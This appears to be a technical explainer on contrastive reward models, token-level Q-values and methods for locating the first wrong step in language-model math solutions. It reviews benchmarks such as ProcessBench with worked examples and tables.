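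Like labels copied from final outcomes, these labels are crude, because even a sound step in a rejected solution can serve as a negative goal. If both solutions open with the same words, the same hidden states appear on both sides of the comparison. The network can't give the same state both a high and a low similarity, so states from shared openings should end up with middling similarities.

### From a hidden state to a score

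After training the reward model, Nath and colleagues ran all the preferred answers through it and averaged the hidden states at their final tokens to get a goal state. The Q-value of a token is the cosine similarity between its hidden state and the goal state. All the math problems share one goal state, so it represents what correct, finished solutions have in common rather than the answer to any particular problem.

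Real hidden states in this model have 4,096 numbers, but two are enough for an example. Suppose two good answers end in the states (2, 5) and (4, 3). The goal state is their average, (3, 4), which has length 5. A solution then passes through three tokens:

| Token's hidden state | Dot product with goal state | Length of hidden state | Cosine (Q-value) | σ(cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 3) | 24 | 5 | 0.96 | 0.72 |
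| (4, −3) | 0 | 5 | 0 | 0.50 |
| (−4, 2) | −4 | 4.47 | −0.18 | 0.46 |

The scores in the last column can rank prefixes, but they are not calibrated probabilities of success. Each score is the sigmoid of a cosine, which lies between −1 and 1, so the score always lies between about 0.27 and 0.73, even for a prefix that is certain to fail or succeed. A cosine of 0 gives a score of 0.5, but this need not mean a 50% chance of success.

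The case for calling this cosine a Q-value comes from contrastive reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns to reach goals. There, the Q-value of an action is the chance of reaching a given goal state afterwards. According to *Three Steps at a Time* (2026), the exponential of the learned similarity equals this Q-value up to a constant once training reaches its optimum. The reason lies in the loss. For a given source and goal, it is lowest when

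e^f = p⁺ / p⁻,

where p⁺ is how often the goal follows that source and p⁻ is how often it appears among the negatives. If the negatives come from the whole dataset, p⁻ is the same for every source, and e^f is proportional to the chance of reaching the goal.

Nath and colleagues' version departs from this theory in two ways. Their f is a cosine, which limits e^f to between 0.37 and 2.72, but a goal ten times as common among the positives as among the negatives would require a ratio of 10. They also take negatives from the rejected answer to the same problem, so p⁻ changes with the problem. The resulting score is closer to a measure of how typical a state is of good answers rather than bad ones. Two prefixes with the same chance of success can get different scores if they belong to different problems.

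### Telling correct solutions from wrong ones

For the first test, the base model wrote one greedy solution to each test problem. Nath and colleagues compared their reward model with one trained on the same pairs using only the preference loss. They also tried a version of the contrastive loss whose negatives could come from any problem. The table gives the AUROC of each model's reward for the finished solutions. GSM8K and MATH resemble the training data, and the other five datasets test whether the improvement transfers.

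| Test set | Preference loss only | Contrastive loss, negatives from same problem | Contrastive loss, negatives from any problem |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.805 | 0.852 | 0.801 |
| MATH | 0.618 | 0.708 | 0.626 |
| algebra222 | 0.850 | 0.879 | 0.832 |
| GSM-Hard | 0.768 | 0.781 | 0.716 |
| Asdiv | 0.829 | 0.854 | 0.723 |
| mawps | 0.775 | 0.819 | 0.760 |
| svamp | 0.761 | 0.841 | 0.802 |

The contrastive loss helped on every set, though on MATH the improved model still ranked a wrong solution above a correct one about 29% of the time. These figures measure the final reward, not the token-level cosine. They are evidence that better hidden states help the reward model score finished solutions more accurately.

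Drawing negatives from any problem followed the theory more closely but made the method worse at detecting errors, often worse than the ordinary reward model. This is probably because a random negative usually concerns a different subject, so the network can tell a solution about donuts from one about trains without learning anything about correctness. Using a rejected solution to the same problem as the negative removes that shortcut.

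Taking the goal states only from the last tenth of each answer lowered the AUROC from 0.819 to 0.729 on mawps and from 0.841 to 0.761 on svamp. Averaging the goal states across a training batch gave AUROCs close to the main method's on most datasets and a higher one on svamp (0.863).

#### Scores for unfinished solutions

For each problem, Nath and colleagues also took 50 sampled solutions and scored the first 10% of each, then the first 20%, and so on. For both reward models, AUROC tended to rise as more of the solution was included. The contrastive model had a higher AUROC at most points and fewer sudden drops.

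This test again used the reward rather than the cosine, but the two differ little. On partial GSM8K solutions, their correlation was 0.983 after 20% of the text and 0.988 after 80%. The linear layer computes the reward as a weighted sum of the hidden state's numbers, and the cosine is also a weighted sum, divided by the vectors' lengths. If their weights point in nearly the same direction and the hidden states have similar lengths, the scores will be almost the same apart from scale.

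The cosine therefore adds little information beyond the reward at the same token. Its practical advantage is that a developer can change the goal state without retraining.

The close match is a drawback when the reward should penalise incompleteness, because an unfinished text can get a high reward if it looks likely to end well. When Nath and colleagues replaced the linear layer with a small network of several layers, the correlation fell to between 0.87 and 0.92, and the AUROC fell to 0.832 on GSM8K and 0.693 on MATH.

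They also used the reward to train the base model with PPO. The trained model solved 45.1% of MATH problems, compared with 43.4% for a model trained with the ordinary reward and 43.6% for the base model before PPO. On GSM8K, the three models solved 80.5%, 79.3% and 75.9%, respectively. They found no sign of reward hacking over five rounds of PPO.

#### What the heat maps show

To see whether the cosine could locate errors, Nath and colleagues coloured the tokens of several solutions by their Q-values. One problem asks for the total cost of 3 dozen donuts at $68 per dozen, 2 dozen mini cupcakes at $80 per dozen and 6 dozen mini cheesecakes at $55 per dozen. The correct total is $694. The model's code multiplied each price by an extra 12, as if it were the price of a single pastry, and got $8,328. The Q-value dropped where the code made this mistake with the donuts. In its own account of the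 work, Scale AI says the Q-value quickly turns negative there and suggests resampling as one possible correction.

In another problem, 20% of a dance class takes contemporary dance and 25% of the *remaining* students take jazz. The score shifted where the solution added the two percentages as though both applied to the whole class.

The appendix includes two less successful examples, about hurdle times and a drive home, in which the scores were noisy and did not pinpoint the error. The donut and dance solutions were among those that a filter had already discarded for low scores, so they can't show how often the score misses an error or how often it drops in a correct solution, though the filtering experiment gives some idea of the latter.

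### Discarding samples with a low-scoring token

For this experiment, Nath and colleagues took 50 sampled solutions to each problem and discarded every solution in which any token had a Q-value below 0. They then took a majority vote among the rest.

| | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of vote among all 50 | 84.8% | 55.6% |
| Accuracy of vote after filtering | 86.0% | 59.6% |
| Share of samples correct before filtering | 74.9% | 40.2% |
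| Share of remaining samples correct | 84.0% | 52.0% |
| Samples discarded | 35.9% | 65.6% |
| Tokens saved by stopping at the first negative score | 25.5% | 55.6% |

The filter improved the vote but discarded many correct solutions. On MATH, about 20.1 of the 50 samples were correct. The filter kept 17.2 samples, of which 52.0%, or about 8.9, were correct. It therefore discarded roughly 55% of the correct samples and 72% of the wrong ones. The same calculation for GSM8K gives 28% of the correct samples and 59% of the wrong ones.

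These figures are estimates because they come from multiplying averages over all problems. If easier problems kept more of their samples, which seems likely, the true loss of correct samples was somewhat smaller. The vote can still give the right answer after such losses, because that answer only has to be the most common one among the remaining samples.

The filter discards a solution if even one token has a negative score, so rare scoring mistakes can make it discard many sound solutions. If each token in a sound solution had a 0.5% chance of a mistaken negative score, independently of the others, the filter would discard 39% of sound solutions with 100 tokens and 63% of those with 200. Scores of neighbouring tokens are not independent, but longer solutions still give the filter more chances to make a mistake. The cut-off of 0 also has no fixed relation to the chance of success, so a developer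 would do better to choose the cut-off using held-out solutions and a limit on false alarms.

The flags seem to have come early. If the discarded samples were about as long as the rest, the first negative score came on average about 15% of the way through them for MATH and 29% for GSM8K. Many of these flags probably came before any visible mistake. A poor opening or a hard problem can make failure likely, so such a flag can be a reasonable forecast of failure, but it doesn't show where the reasoning went wrong.

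#### What the token scores add

A simpler method did as well as the token filter. Nath and colleagues ranked the 50 finished solutions by the contrastive model's final reward and took a vote among the top five. This gave 86.2% on GSM8K and 59.7% on MATH, compared with 86.0% and 59.6% for the token filter. When they ranked with the ordinary reward model instead, the top-five vote gave 84.3% and 54.0%, slightly worse than voting among all 50. Contrastive training improved the selection, but reading the score at every token did not make the vote more accurate than using the final reward alone.

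The filter may have left a slightly better pool of solutions. On MATH, 52.0% of the samples it kept were correct, compared with 50.3% of the top ten by final reward and 47.0% of the top 25. But the comparison is uneven because the filter can keep many samples for an easy problem and few for a hard one.

The main benefit of token scores is that a decoder could stop a bad solution early, whereas ranking by final reward requires all 50 solutions to be complete. The table's figures for saved tokens measure this benefit against writing and scoring every solution in full. The comparison with a plain vote is less favorable because a vote needs no scorer. The reward model is as large as the base model, so scoring a token takes about as much arithmetic as writing one. Compared with a plain vote, filtering would therefore reduce total computation by about 11% on MATH but increase it by 49% on GSM8K.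 Early stopping would be more attractive with a much smaller scorer, or with batching, since a reward model can process several finished tokens at once.

#### How the goal state affects the filter

The filter's performance depends on which tokens are used to define the goal state. Using randomly chosen tokens from the preferred answers instead of the final ones barely changed voting accuracy on GSM8K (85.9%) but lowered it on MATH from 59.6% to 57.3%. The share of correct answers among the MATH samples left after filtering fell from 52.0% to 45.3%.

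Nath and colleagues also varied the number of answers from 1 to 30,000. With more preferred answers, the filter discarded more samples, but the share of correct samples among those it kept stayed about the same. Using rejected answers, alone or mixed with preferred ones, made the results worse. Adding doubtful examples to a small, reliable set may therefore make the filter worse.

### Steering towards a prototype

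With a different goal state, the same similarity can steer a model towards qualities such as helpfulness. For this experiment, Nath and colleagues trained a Llama-3-8B-Instruct reward model on 169,352 pairs of chat responses. The contrastive loss raised its accuracy at picking the preferred response from 68.2% to 70.5%.

The goal state, called a prototype, comes from responses in HelpSteer, an NVIDIA dataset in which people rate helpfulness, correctness, coherence and complexity. The main text describes the prototype as the average of 20 responses that scored highly on all four qualities. The appendix describes drawing 20 responses for each quality, so the exact method is unclear.

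Llama then wrote its responses with a beam search over chunks of up to 52 tokens. The search multiplied each chunk's probability by its similarity to the prototype and preferred the partial responses with the highest product. For example, a chunk with probability 0.3 and similarity 0.7 would score 0.21 and rank above one with probability 0.5 and similarity 0.3, which would score 0.15. An implementation has to keep the similarities positive, because two negative cosines would otherwise multiply to a positive score.

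The baseline was a Llama model fine-tuned on the same examples and guided by its own confidence in each chunk. GPT-4 compared the two models' responses to 1,790 HelpSteer prompts, judging each comparison five times. The prototype's win rates were:

- 54.8% for helpfulness
- 56.1% for correctness
- 58.3% for coherence
- 60.8% for complexity

The abstract describes the helpfulness result as a 9.6% improvement, which is the gap between 54.8% and the baseline's 45.2%. With this many prompts, even that gap is unlikely to be due to chance. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the contrastive loss, because the baseline differed in both its weights and source of guidance. A fairer test would run the same search with hidden states from an ordinary reward model.

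The sample responses also raise doubts about the judgments. When asked what type of poem a passage came from, the baseline answered that it was a prose poem, and the guided model gave the same answer but added a definition. Such padding may help explain why complexity improved most, especially since language models often favour longer responses when judging.

Other samples contain plain errors. In a comparison of pounds and ounces, the guided model gave the right conversions but placed the pound in the metric system. Nath and colleagues still count this response as correct. Another prompt asked the model to remove the spelling mistakes and false statements from a passage about slot machines. The guided response kept "bankrup", "strategis" and a false claim that modern machines do not produce random results. A response about the 2008 financial crisis made the same point about regulation and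 lending three times.

These failures are unsurprising because the prototype is an average of good responses to *other* questions. It can favour text that resembles a good answer in style or detail, but it contains no facts for checking the new answer.

### Similarity without contrastive training

Language models' hidden states can separate correct solutions from wrong ones even without a contrastive loss, but not reliably. *Right Makes Might* (2026) examined ten solutions by Qwen3-4B to each of 1,000 math problems. At the token just before the final answer, pairs of correct solutions tended to have more similar hidden states than pairs that included a wrong one. At the start of the answer, almost all pairs had a similarity near 1. A token's position can therefore affect the similarity between hidden states more than the quality of the reasoning does, which is a problem for a filter that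 uses the same cut-off at every token.

With Qwen2.5-32B, *Measuring Reasoning Utility in LLMs via Conditional Entropy Reduction* (2025) found that similarity between the text so far and the correct answer generally increased as the model reasoned, but barely distinguished correct chains from incorrect ones. Without suitable training, similarity to a goal can measure how far a solution has progressed rather than whether it is right.

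Cosines may also suit some models better than others. *Spatiotemporal Hidden-State Dynamics as a Signature of Internal Reasoning* (2026) predicted correctness from how hidden states change between tokens and between layers. On the Qwen3 reasoning models, cosine measures did much worse than measures based on straight-line distance, and the token-to-token cosine measure often did worse than chance. On Qwen2.5-Math-7B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, the cosine measures sometimes did as well or better. The useful signal in the reasoning models seemed to be mainly the size of the changes, which a cosine ignores.

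Nath and colleagues' CodeLlama model is more like the older models. A contrastive loss might move the signal into the direction of the hidden states, but that needs testing on models that write long chains of reasoning.

### Later attempts to score every token

The closest follow-up, *Augmenting Large Reasoning Models with Contrastive Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, had disappointing results. Shah, Wang and Yan tried to train a similar critic for Countdown, a game in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They first used language models to read the reasoning, but models with 3 billion parameters were too slow and smaller ones learned little. They then switched to a network with fewer than a million parameters that read only the numbers.

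This network received the four starting numbers, an intermediate set, and a later set that served as the goal. Because the goal was always reachable from the starting numbers, the network learned a shortcut that reduced its loss without evaluating the intermediate step. Its representation of the goals mostly separated odd numbers from even ones. Removing the starting numbers and using the final target as the goal produced more informative representations.

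Even the improved critic made reinforcement learning worse. Adding its scores to the usual reward for a correct answer lowered a Qwen model's success rate from about 80% to 70% and a Llama model's from about 75% to 63%. When Shah and colleagues replaced the critic with an exact search that determined whether the target was still reachable, the Qwen model reached 90%. Accurate feedback on intermediate steps was therefore useful, and the critic's errors probably caused the decline. The experiment used a different network, task and contrastive loss, and it trained the language model instead of guiding it with fixed weights, so it is not a direct replication.

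#### Using the probability of the next token

Another approach uses the base model's probabilities to constrain the scores. A prefix's value is the average of the values after each possible next token, weighted by that token's probability. If values lie between 0 and 1, adding a token with probability p can therefore change the value by at most 1 − p. For example, a token with a probability of 99% can change the chance of success by at most one percentage point.

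*Intra-Trajectory Consistency for Reward Modeling* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2025) turns this relationship into an additional loss that trains a reward model to give neighbouring prefixes similar scores, especially when the token between them is highly probable. Adding it raised average accuracy on RewardBench, which tests reward models on complete answers, from 73.0% to 75.8% for a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model trained on 40,000 examples.

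By the same limit, a large drop on a heat map at a token the base model was almost certain to write can't reflect a real change in its chance of success, even if that token contains the mistake. If the model was almost certain to make the mistake, its chance of success was already low beforehand, so an accurate base-model Q-value would fall earlier, at the choice that made the mistake likely. This is another reason why the lowest score or the sharpest drop may not mark the first wrong token.

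#### Predicting the final reward directly

A reward model can also learn to score prefixes without a goal state. Nikulkov (2026), in *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions*, kept the ordinary preference loss and added two penalties for every unfinished answer:

- the squared difference between the prefix's score and the score of the complete answer
- the squared difference between the prefix's score and the score one token later

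Both methods treat the later score as a fixed target, so training changes the prediction rather than the outcome being predicted. They are the copied-outcome and temporal-difference methods, but they use the reward model's own final score instead of a correctness label.

To test the scores, Nikulkov cut preferred and rejected answers in half and measured how often the preferred half scored higher. A Llama model with 8 billion parameters improved from 51.1%, which is close to chance, to 84.7%. Its accuracy on complete answers barely changed, from 92.6% to 92.5%. Smaller Qwen3 models benefited less. Accuracy on half-answers rose from 52.3% to 57.6% with 1.7 billion parameters, and from 60.1% to 88.9% with 32 billion.

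In one example, a response listed the first ten Fibonacci numbers but wrote 10 instead of 8. The score fell sharply at the wrong number and partly recovered over the later numbers, which were correct. The recovery is consistent with the score predicting the final reward rather than measuring correctness.

The experiments did not include Nath and colleagues' method, so they can't show whether it is more accurate than direct prediction. Direct prediction is simpler to interpret, because its target is the expected final reward rather than similarity to an average answer. But the learned scores only approximate that expectation, and they rely on the assumption that the rest of the text will resemble the training data.

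Nikulkov also trained a version on math solutions labelled only by their final answers and tested it on ProcessBench, where a model must find the earliest error in a solution. It averaged 44.9 out of 100, slightly above the 43.2 scored by the best other model trained without step labels. A much larger process reward model trained on step labels scored 78.3.

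## Finding the first wrong step

Readers of Nath and colleagues' heat maps have to judge by eye where a score drops. An automatic detector needs a rule that takes a list of scores and returns either the number of the first wrong step or the result "all steps correct". It also needs scores that respond to mistakes, and such scores are harder to get than the best illustrations suggest.

### Three rules and a worked equation

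Each rule below uses one score per step, where a higher score is better.

- First low score: go through the steps in order and flag the first one that scores below a cut-off. If none does, report no error.
- Largest drop: subtract each step's score from the score just before it, starting with the prompt's score. Flag the step with the largest fall, or report no error if that fall is below a set minimum.
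- Lowest score: flag the step with the lowest score, or report no error if that score is above a cut-off.

The first-low-score rule can run while the model is still writing. The other two need the whole solution, because a later step may have a larger drop or a lower score.

Li and Li give an example in which their Process Q-value Model and an ordinary classifier score the same wrong solution, which Llama-3-70B-Instruct wrote in seven steps. The task is to solve x = √(11 − 2x) + 4.

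| Step | Result | Process Q-value Model | Classifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | x − 4 = √(11 − 2x) | 0.424 | 0.916 |
| 2 | (x − 4)² = (√(11 − 2x))² | 0.487 | 0.882 |
| 3 | x² − 8x + 16 = 11 − 2x | 0.482 | 0.848 |
| 4 | x² − 8x + 5 = 2x | 0.004 | 0.628 |
| 5 | x² − 10x + 5 = 0 | 0.004 | 0.584 |
| 6 | (x − 5)(x − 1) = 0 | 0.002 | 0.489 |
| 7 | The answer is 5 and 1 | 0.001 | 0.399 |

Step 4 loses a minus sign. Its right-hand side should be −2x. The largest-drop rule finds this step with either set of scores. The Q-value model's score falls by 0.478 there, and the classifier's score falls by 0.220, more than twice the classifier's next-largest fall.

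The first-low-score rule depends on the cut-off. At 0.5, it flags step 6 with the classifier and step 1 with the Q-value model, which scores even the correct steps slightly below 0.5. A cut-off between 0.004 and 0.424 would work for the Q-value model, and one between 0.628 and 0.848 would work for the classifier. The Q-value model's wider range is an advantage because a developer has to choose one cut-off for many solutions.

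The lowest-score rule flags step 7 in both cases, three steps after the first error. Li and Li's theory predicts this, because the optimal writer's Q-values keep falling as wrong steps accumulate. The lowest score can help decide whether a solution contains an error, but it is a poor way to locate the first one.

The final answer is wrong because squaring both sides introduced a false root, x = 1, for which the right-hand side of the original equation is √9 + 4 = 7. The sign error doesn't affect the answer. Correct algebra would give x² − 6x + 5 = 0, which factors into the equation in step 6, so step 6 happens to undo the mistake even though it doesn't follow from step 5. A solver that checked both roots after step 6 would have kept only 5 and succeeded.

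The score of 0.002 at step 6 is therefore a reasonable judgment of the reasoning so far, but it may be much too low as a forecast of success. The training data could explain this, because every step after the first error is labeled wrong, whether or not the solution can still succeed.

### Why a fall in value is not the same as an error

Once a prefix contains an error, every longer prefix contains it too, so *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) labels prefixes instead of single steps as correct or incorrect. If a solver gets x = 2 instead of x = 3 and then doubles it to get 4, the doubling is valid arithmetic on a wrong number, and calling that step right or wrong would be arbitrary. As a prefix grows, its label can change only once, from correct to incorrect, at the first error, although its value can fall and rise many times.

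Three invented cases show how far the two can diverge.

A wrong step may lower the value only slightly if the model usually corrects it later. For example, a model might write 7 × 8 = 54 in a long calculation where its chance of success would otherwise be 0.80. If it corrects the error nine times in ten, it then has the same 0.80 chance as before, but otherwise it fails. Its chance of success after the error is 0.9 × 0.80 = 0.72, so the error lowers the value by only 0.08.

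**A correct step can lead to work that the model rarely finishes correctly.** For example, a model might decide to solve a counting problem by listing all 400 cases. The plan is valid, but the model nearly always loses track, so its chance of success falls from 0.60 to 0.10.

The Q-value may not drop at a wrong step that still leads to the right answer. For example, a model asked for the area of a triangle with sides 5, 12 and 13 writes that any triangle's area is half the product of its two shorter sides. This is true only of right-angled triangles, but this triangle is right-angled, so the answer of 30 is correct and the value stays close to 1.

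With exact Q-values and a cut-off of 0.5, a detector would flag only the counting solution, which is the one without an error. The flag would still be useful for steering, because the model should try another plan, but it would be a false alarm for a teacher marking the solution.

Solutions to hard problems often reach the correct final answer despite a wrong step. For *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), experts looked for the first wrong step in solutions by open Qwen and Llama models. Among solutions with a correct final answer, the share that contained an error was 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and 51.8% on Omni-MATH. The last two sets consist mainly of olympiad-level problems, and even a perfect prediction of whether the final answer is correct would miss many errors on them.

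The same gap affects training labels. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that a rollout can reach the correct answer by an invalid path. *An Efficient and Precise Training Data Construction Framework for Process-supervised Reward Model* (2025) describes binary search for the first error as a way to save rollouts. This method assumes that rollouts succeed before the error and fail after it, so it could mark the sound plan in the counting case as the first error and miss the corrected slip in the other case.

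### Locating inserted mistakes

The easiest way to test a detector is to insert a mistake at a known place. Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025) did this with GSM8K in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. They used inverse reinforcement learning, which infers a reward from examples of good behaviour, to train a critic to distinguish two groups of solutions. The first group contained expert solutions and model solutions with the same answers. The second contained model solutions with different answers and expert solutions with deliberate errors.

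The test used correct solutions by Qwen2.5-7B, with one number or operator changed in each and the final answer left as it was. The largest-drop rule was then applied to the token scores. A drop counted as a hit if it was within one token of the change, or within seven under a looser standard. One version of the critic was trained on labels at every token and another on labels at every fifteenth token. The table gives hit rates in percent, with the rate expected by chance in brackets.

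| Critic built on | Every token, within 1 | Every token, within 7 | Every 15th token, within 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 47.6 (11.4) | 54.9 (31.3) | 65.5 (52.3) |
| Llama3.1-8B | 65.8 (12.1) | 80.6 (33.1) | 86.1 (56.0) |
| Qwen3-4B | 62.0 (11.7) | 70.3 (31.8) | 78.9 (52.9) |

The 65.8% within one token is a stronger result than the 86.1% highlighted in the abstract. It is more than five times the chance rate, while chance would already give 56.0% on the test behind the 86.1%. The one-token result shows that a critic without human step labels can locate a mistake quite precisely.

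The test is easier than real use. Every solution contains exactly one error, so the rule is never applied to a correct solution, and the hit rate doesn't measure false alarms. The text after the change still relies on the original number or operator, which creates a contradiction that a natural mistake might not. The critic was also trained on deliberately corrupted solutions, so it may have learned to recognise edits of this kind.

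### Locating natural mistakes

ProcessBench avoids these problems by using 3,400 solutions that twelve language models wrote, with no errors inserted afterward. A detector must identify the first wrong step or report that there is none. At least three experts had to agree on each label, and Zheng and colleagues discarded about 30% of the solutions because no three of five experts agreed. This leaves out some of the most ambiguous cases, but even among the wrong Omni-MATH solutions that remained, the first three experts all agreed only 47.8% of the time.

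The score, called F1, is the harmonic mean of two accuracies: the share of flawed solutions in which the detector names exactly the right step, and the share of sound solutions that it leaves unflagged. If these are a and b, then

F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

F1 is the harmonic mean of the share of errors a detector locates and the share of correct solutions it accepts, so it stays close to the lower of the two. A process reward model trained on Math-Shepherd's rollout labels located 32.4% of the errors on GSM8K and accepted 91.7% of the correct solutions, which gives an F1 of 47.9, compared with an ordinary average of 62.1. A detector that never flags anything scores 0 because it locates no errors.

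| Detector | How it works | GSM8K | Omni-MATH | Average of four sets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd, 7B | Trained on rollout labels | 47.9 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Scores each step | 70.8 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Trained on human step labels | 68.2 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | Prompted to find the error | 79.2 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Reasons, then names the step | 88.0 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
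| GPRM-14B | Reasons with later steps in view | 74.7 | 75.3 | 75.8 |
| o1-mini | Reasons, then names the step | 93.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

All of these figures date from 2024 except the score for GPRM-14B, a 14-billion-parameter process reward model that *GPRM* (Zhang, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) presented in November 2026. GPRM-14B scores below the larger process reward model in Nikulkov's comparison, which scores 78.3. The highest score in the November table is still 87.9, from o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024. The table includes no frontier models from 2026, so it doesn't show the limit of what language models can now do.

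The models that wrote out their reasoning before judging did best. They can redo the algebra, whereas a small value model has to produce its score in a single pass. But the value model uses less compute, which matters if a decoder needs a score after every step of every candidate.

#### What later steps reveal

GPRM evaluates each step using the text that follows and its own judgments of earlier steps. Zhang, Jiao and colleagues argue that this helps with exploratory reasoning, where a step may look like a mistake until later steps use it. In their analysis, a model without access to later steps gave the wrong location for the error in 37.6% of cases and missed the error in another 13.2%. With access to later steps, the rate of wrong locations fell to 15.7%.

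GPRM needs the full solution to judge a step. This requires no extra generation when the solution is already complete. During step-by-step search, however, the base model must first extend each candidate into a full solution, so GPRM loses much of the speed that makes early detection attractive. Its benchmark score is also not directly comparable with that of a detector that sees only the prefix.

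#### Harder problems and newer models

*Hard2Verify* (2025) tests detectors on open-ended problems from frontier mathematics. GPT-5 was the best proprietary model overall. Gemini 2.5 Pro came close at labelling every step but was weaker at identifying the first error. The stronger models found the first error more accurately when they labelled every step and a program then picked the first one marked wrong. This procedure could make weaker models less accurate. A detector's score can therefore change with the wording of the request, even when the model stays the same.

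### Which labels teach a model to find errors

To compare training labels, Zhang and colleagues labeled the same 860,000 questions and solutions twice, once using rollouts from a Qwen2.5-Math model and once by having Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution and judge every step. They also trained a model on a smaller set of human labels.

On ProcessBench, human labels gave the best result, followed by judged labels and then rollout labels, even though rollout labels had the most data overall. Rollout labels did relatively well on GSM8K but generalised worse to harder problems. This fits the expert checks, which found few correct answers with flawed reasoning on GSM8K and many on the olympiad sets. ProcessBench tests correctness rather than value, so the ranking doesn't mean that rollout labels are bad estimates of value.

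The model with judged labels averaged an F1 of 46.5, and almost all its mistakes were failures to locate errors. On Omni-MATH, it passed 95.4% of the sound solutions but located only 22.3% of the errors. Such a detector raises few false alarms, but its passing a solution is weak evidence that the solution is correct.

Results from September 2026 also support using checked step labels. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) applied the first-low-score rule with a cut-off of 0.5. Its method beat an ordinary supervised model trained under the same conditions, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had much more step-level supervision, had the best overall result. A model trained on automatically generated pseudo-labels had a very low F1.

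### Confident scores on wrong solutions

If a detector scores some wrong solutions as high as correct ones, changing the cut-off can't separate them. Chen, Liao and colleagues (2024) found this overlap in *AlphaMath Almost Zero*. They added a value model to DeepSeekMath-7B and trained it with tree search, which explores many next steps and updates each step's value using the results that follow. The reward was 1 for a correct final answer and −1 for an incorrect one.

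On the test problems, the Q-values for correct solutions clustered near 1. Those for wrong solutions had two peaks, one near −1, where the value model correctly rated solutions as wrong, and one near 1, where it incorrectly rated them as correct. A cut-off high enough to flag the second group would also flag many correct solutions. An average score for wrong solutions would obscure this problem, because it could fall between the peaks, where few solutions lie.

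The training problems showed no such second peak. Most Q-values for their wrong solutions leaned towards −1, with some higher values for sound steps that led to correct answers along other branches. One likely reason is that the search could check final answers during training, so real rewards corrected the value model's mistakes. At test time, the search had to rely on the value model even for finished solutions. A developer who plots scores only for training problems could therefore miss the most dangerous errors.

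#### Critics that miss changes in value

The largest-drop rule needs accurate changes in value, and a model can predict the general level well without getting the changes right. For instance, it might learn that geometry problems are hard and give every prefix of a geometry solution a low score. These scores would help predict which solutions fail, but not where they go wrong.

In *TPPO*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested the critics that PPO trains alongside a language model. They marked nine points in each response, from 10% to 90% of its length, and sampled 128 completions from each point to estimate its value. They then checked whether the critic's score and this estimate moved in the same direction from one point to the next. The critic was right 50.34% of the time at the first training checkpoint and 45.91% at the last, so training made it slightly worse than random guessing.

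In one response, the model wrongly claimed that x = 0 was the only solution. The estimated chance of success fell by 0.992, but the critic's score rose by 0.036, so no threshold for the minimum drop in that score would have caught the error.

Noise explains part of the low accuracy. With 128 completions per point, the standard error of a difference between two values can reach 0.06, so even a perfect critic would often disagree with the estimated direction of a small change. Wang and colleagues therefore also measured accuracy on only the changes larger than the noise. In a separate experiment that kept the language model fixed, standard critics still got the direction of these changes right only about 51% of the time. However, this measure gives a small change the same weight as a large drop and covers stretches of a tenth of a response, so it doesn't show how often critics detect a single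 wrong step.

Their proposed remedy uses a property of exact values. When a token or step a is added to a prefix, the log-odds of success change by

log [ P(a | success) / P(a | failure) ],

where the probabilities refer to solutions from that prefix that eventually succeed or fail. In the running example, step A appears in 12 of the 36 successes and 48 of the 64 failures. The ratio is (1/3) / (3/4) = 4/9. The odds of success before the step are 0.36/0.64 = 0.5625, and multiplying them by 4/9 gives 0.25, which corresponds to a 20% chance of success. This is exactly A's Q-value.

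The new critic outputs one such change per token and adds them up, instead of predicting each value separately. It still learns only from final outcomes. With the language model fixed, this design raised directional accuracy from 51.1% to 53.9% on the changes that exceeded the noise. The improvement is real but small, and a detector based on these changes would still make many mistakes.

Differences in training and testing may explain why these results seem at odds with the high hit rates on GSM8K. Fanconi and colleagues trained their critic on deliberate errors and tested it on short solutions with obvious local changes. Wang and colleagues tested PPO critics, which learn only from whether long responses succeed, on natural changes in value. The second setting is closer to detecting errors in a model's long reasoning, so a critic left over from PPO training probably can't locate errors without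 further work.

### Asking the model to find its own mistake

A language model can also look for its own errors without a value model. Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs* with eight open models of 3 to 120 billion parameters, on math, science and commonsense questions. Each model wrote its solution one step at a time. If the final answer was wrong, the model had to identify the first wrong step.

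The main measure was the share of clean prefixes, meaning those with no error before the step the model picked out. The share ranged from 36% to 90% across models, and larger models generally did better. When the researchers joined the same solutions into continuous text and prompted the models to quote the faulty passage, the range fell to 17–67%. Numbering the steps is an easy improvement that could help any detector.

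Finding a clean prefix is easier than finding the exact wrong step. A model that always named step 1 would get a perfect score for clean prefixes, but it would discard all its correct work. The larger models weren't doing this, since their choices clustered around the reference step. Three Claude models, not human experts, chose that reference step, and all three agreed in only 68% of cases. The results are therefore better for comparing the two formats than for estimating absolute accuracy.

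The error's location mattered for repair because restarting from an error-free prefix produced a correct answer 2.7 times as often as restarting from one that still contained an error. But in these tests the models had been told that their answers were wrong. When they had to judge that themselves, they flagged 75.7% of wrong responses and 25.1% of correct ones. Over repeated rounds of checking, they became worse at leaving correct responses alone.

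The value model can score a prefix as soon as the base model has written it. The self-check in this study starts after the solution is complete and takes extra generation, but it can explain the suspected mistake. A system could use a score that takes little compute to select suspicious solutions, then use a stronger model to locate any error.

### Testing a detector

Published scores only weakly predict how well a detector will work on another model's text. A developer can run a more relevant test in five stages.

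The test solutions should come from the base model at its normal settings, on problems the detector wasn't trained on. They should include sound solutions, wrong answers, and correct answers with flawed reasoning. At least two experts should mark the first wrong step in each flawed solution without seeing the detector's scores. If the detector is meant to predict success, the developer also needs rollouts from before and after some of the steps, and should report results separately for the expert labels and the rollout labels.

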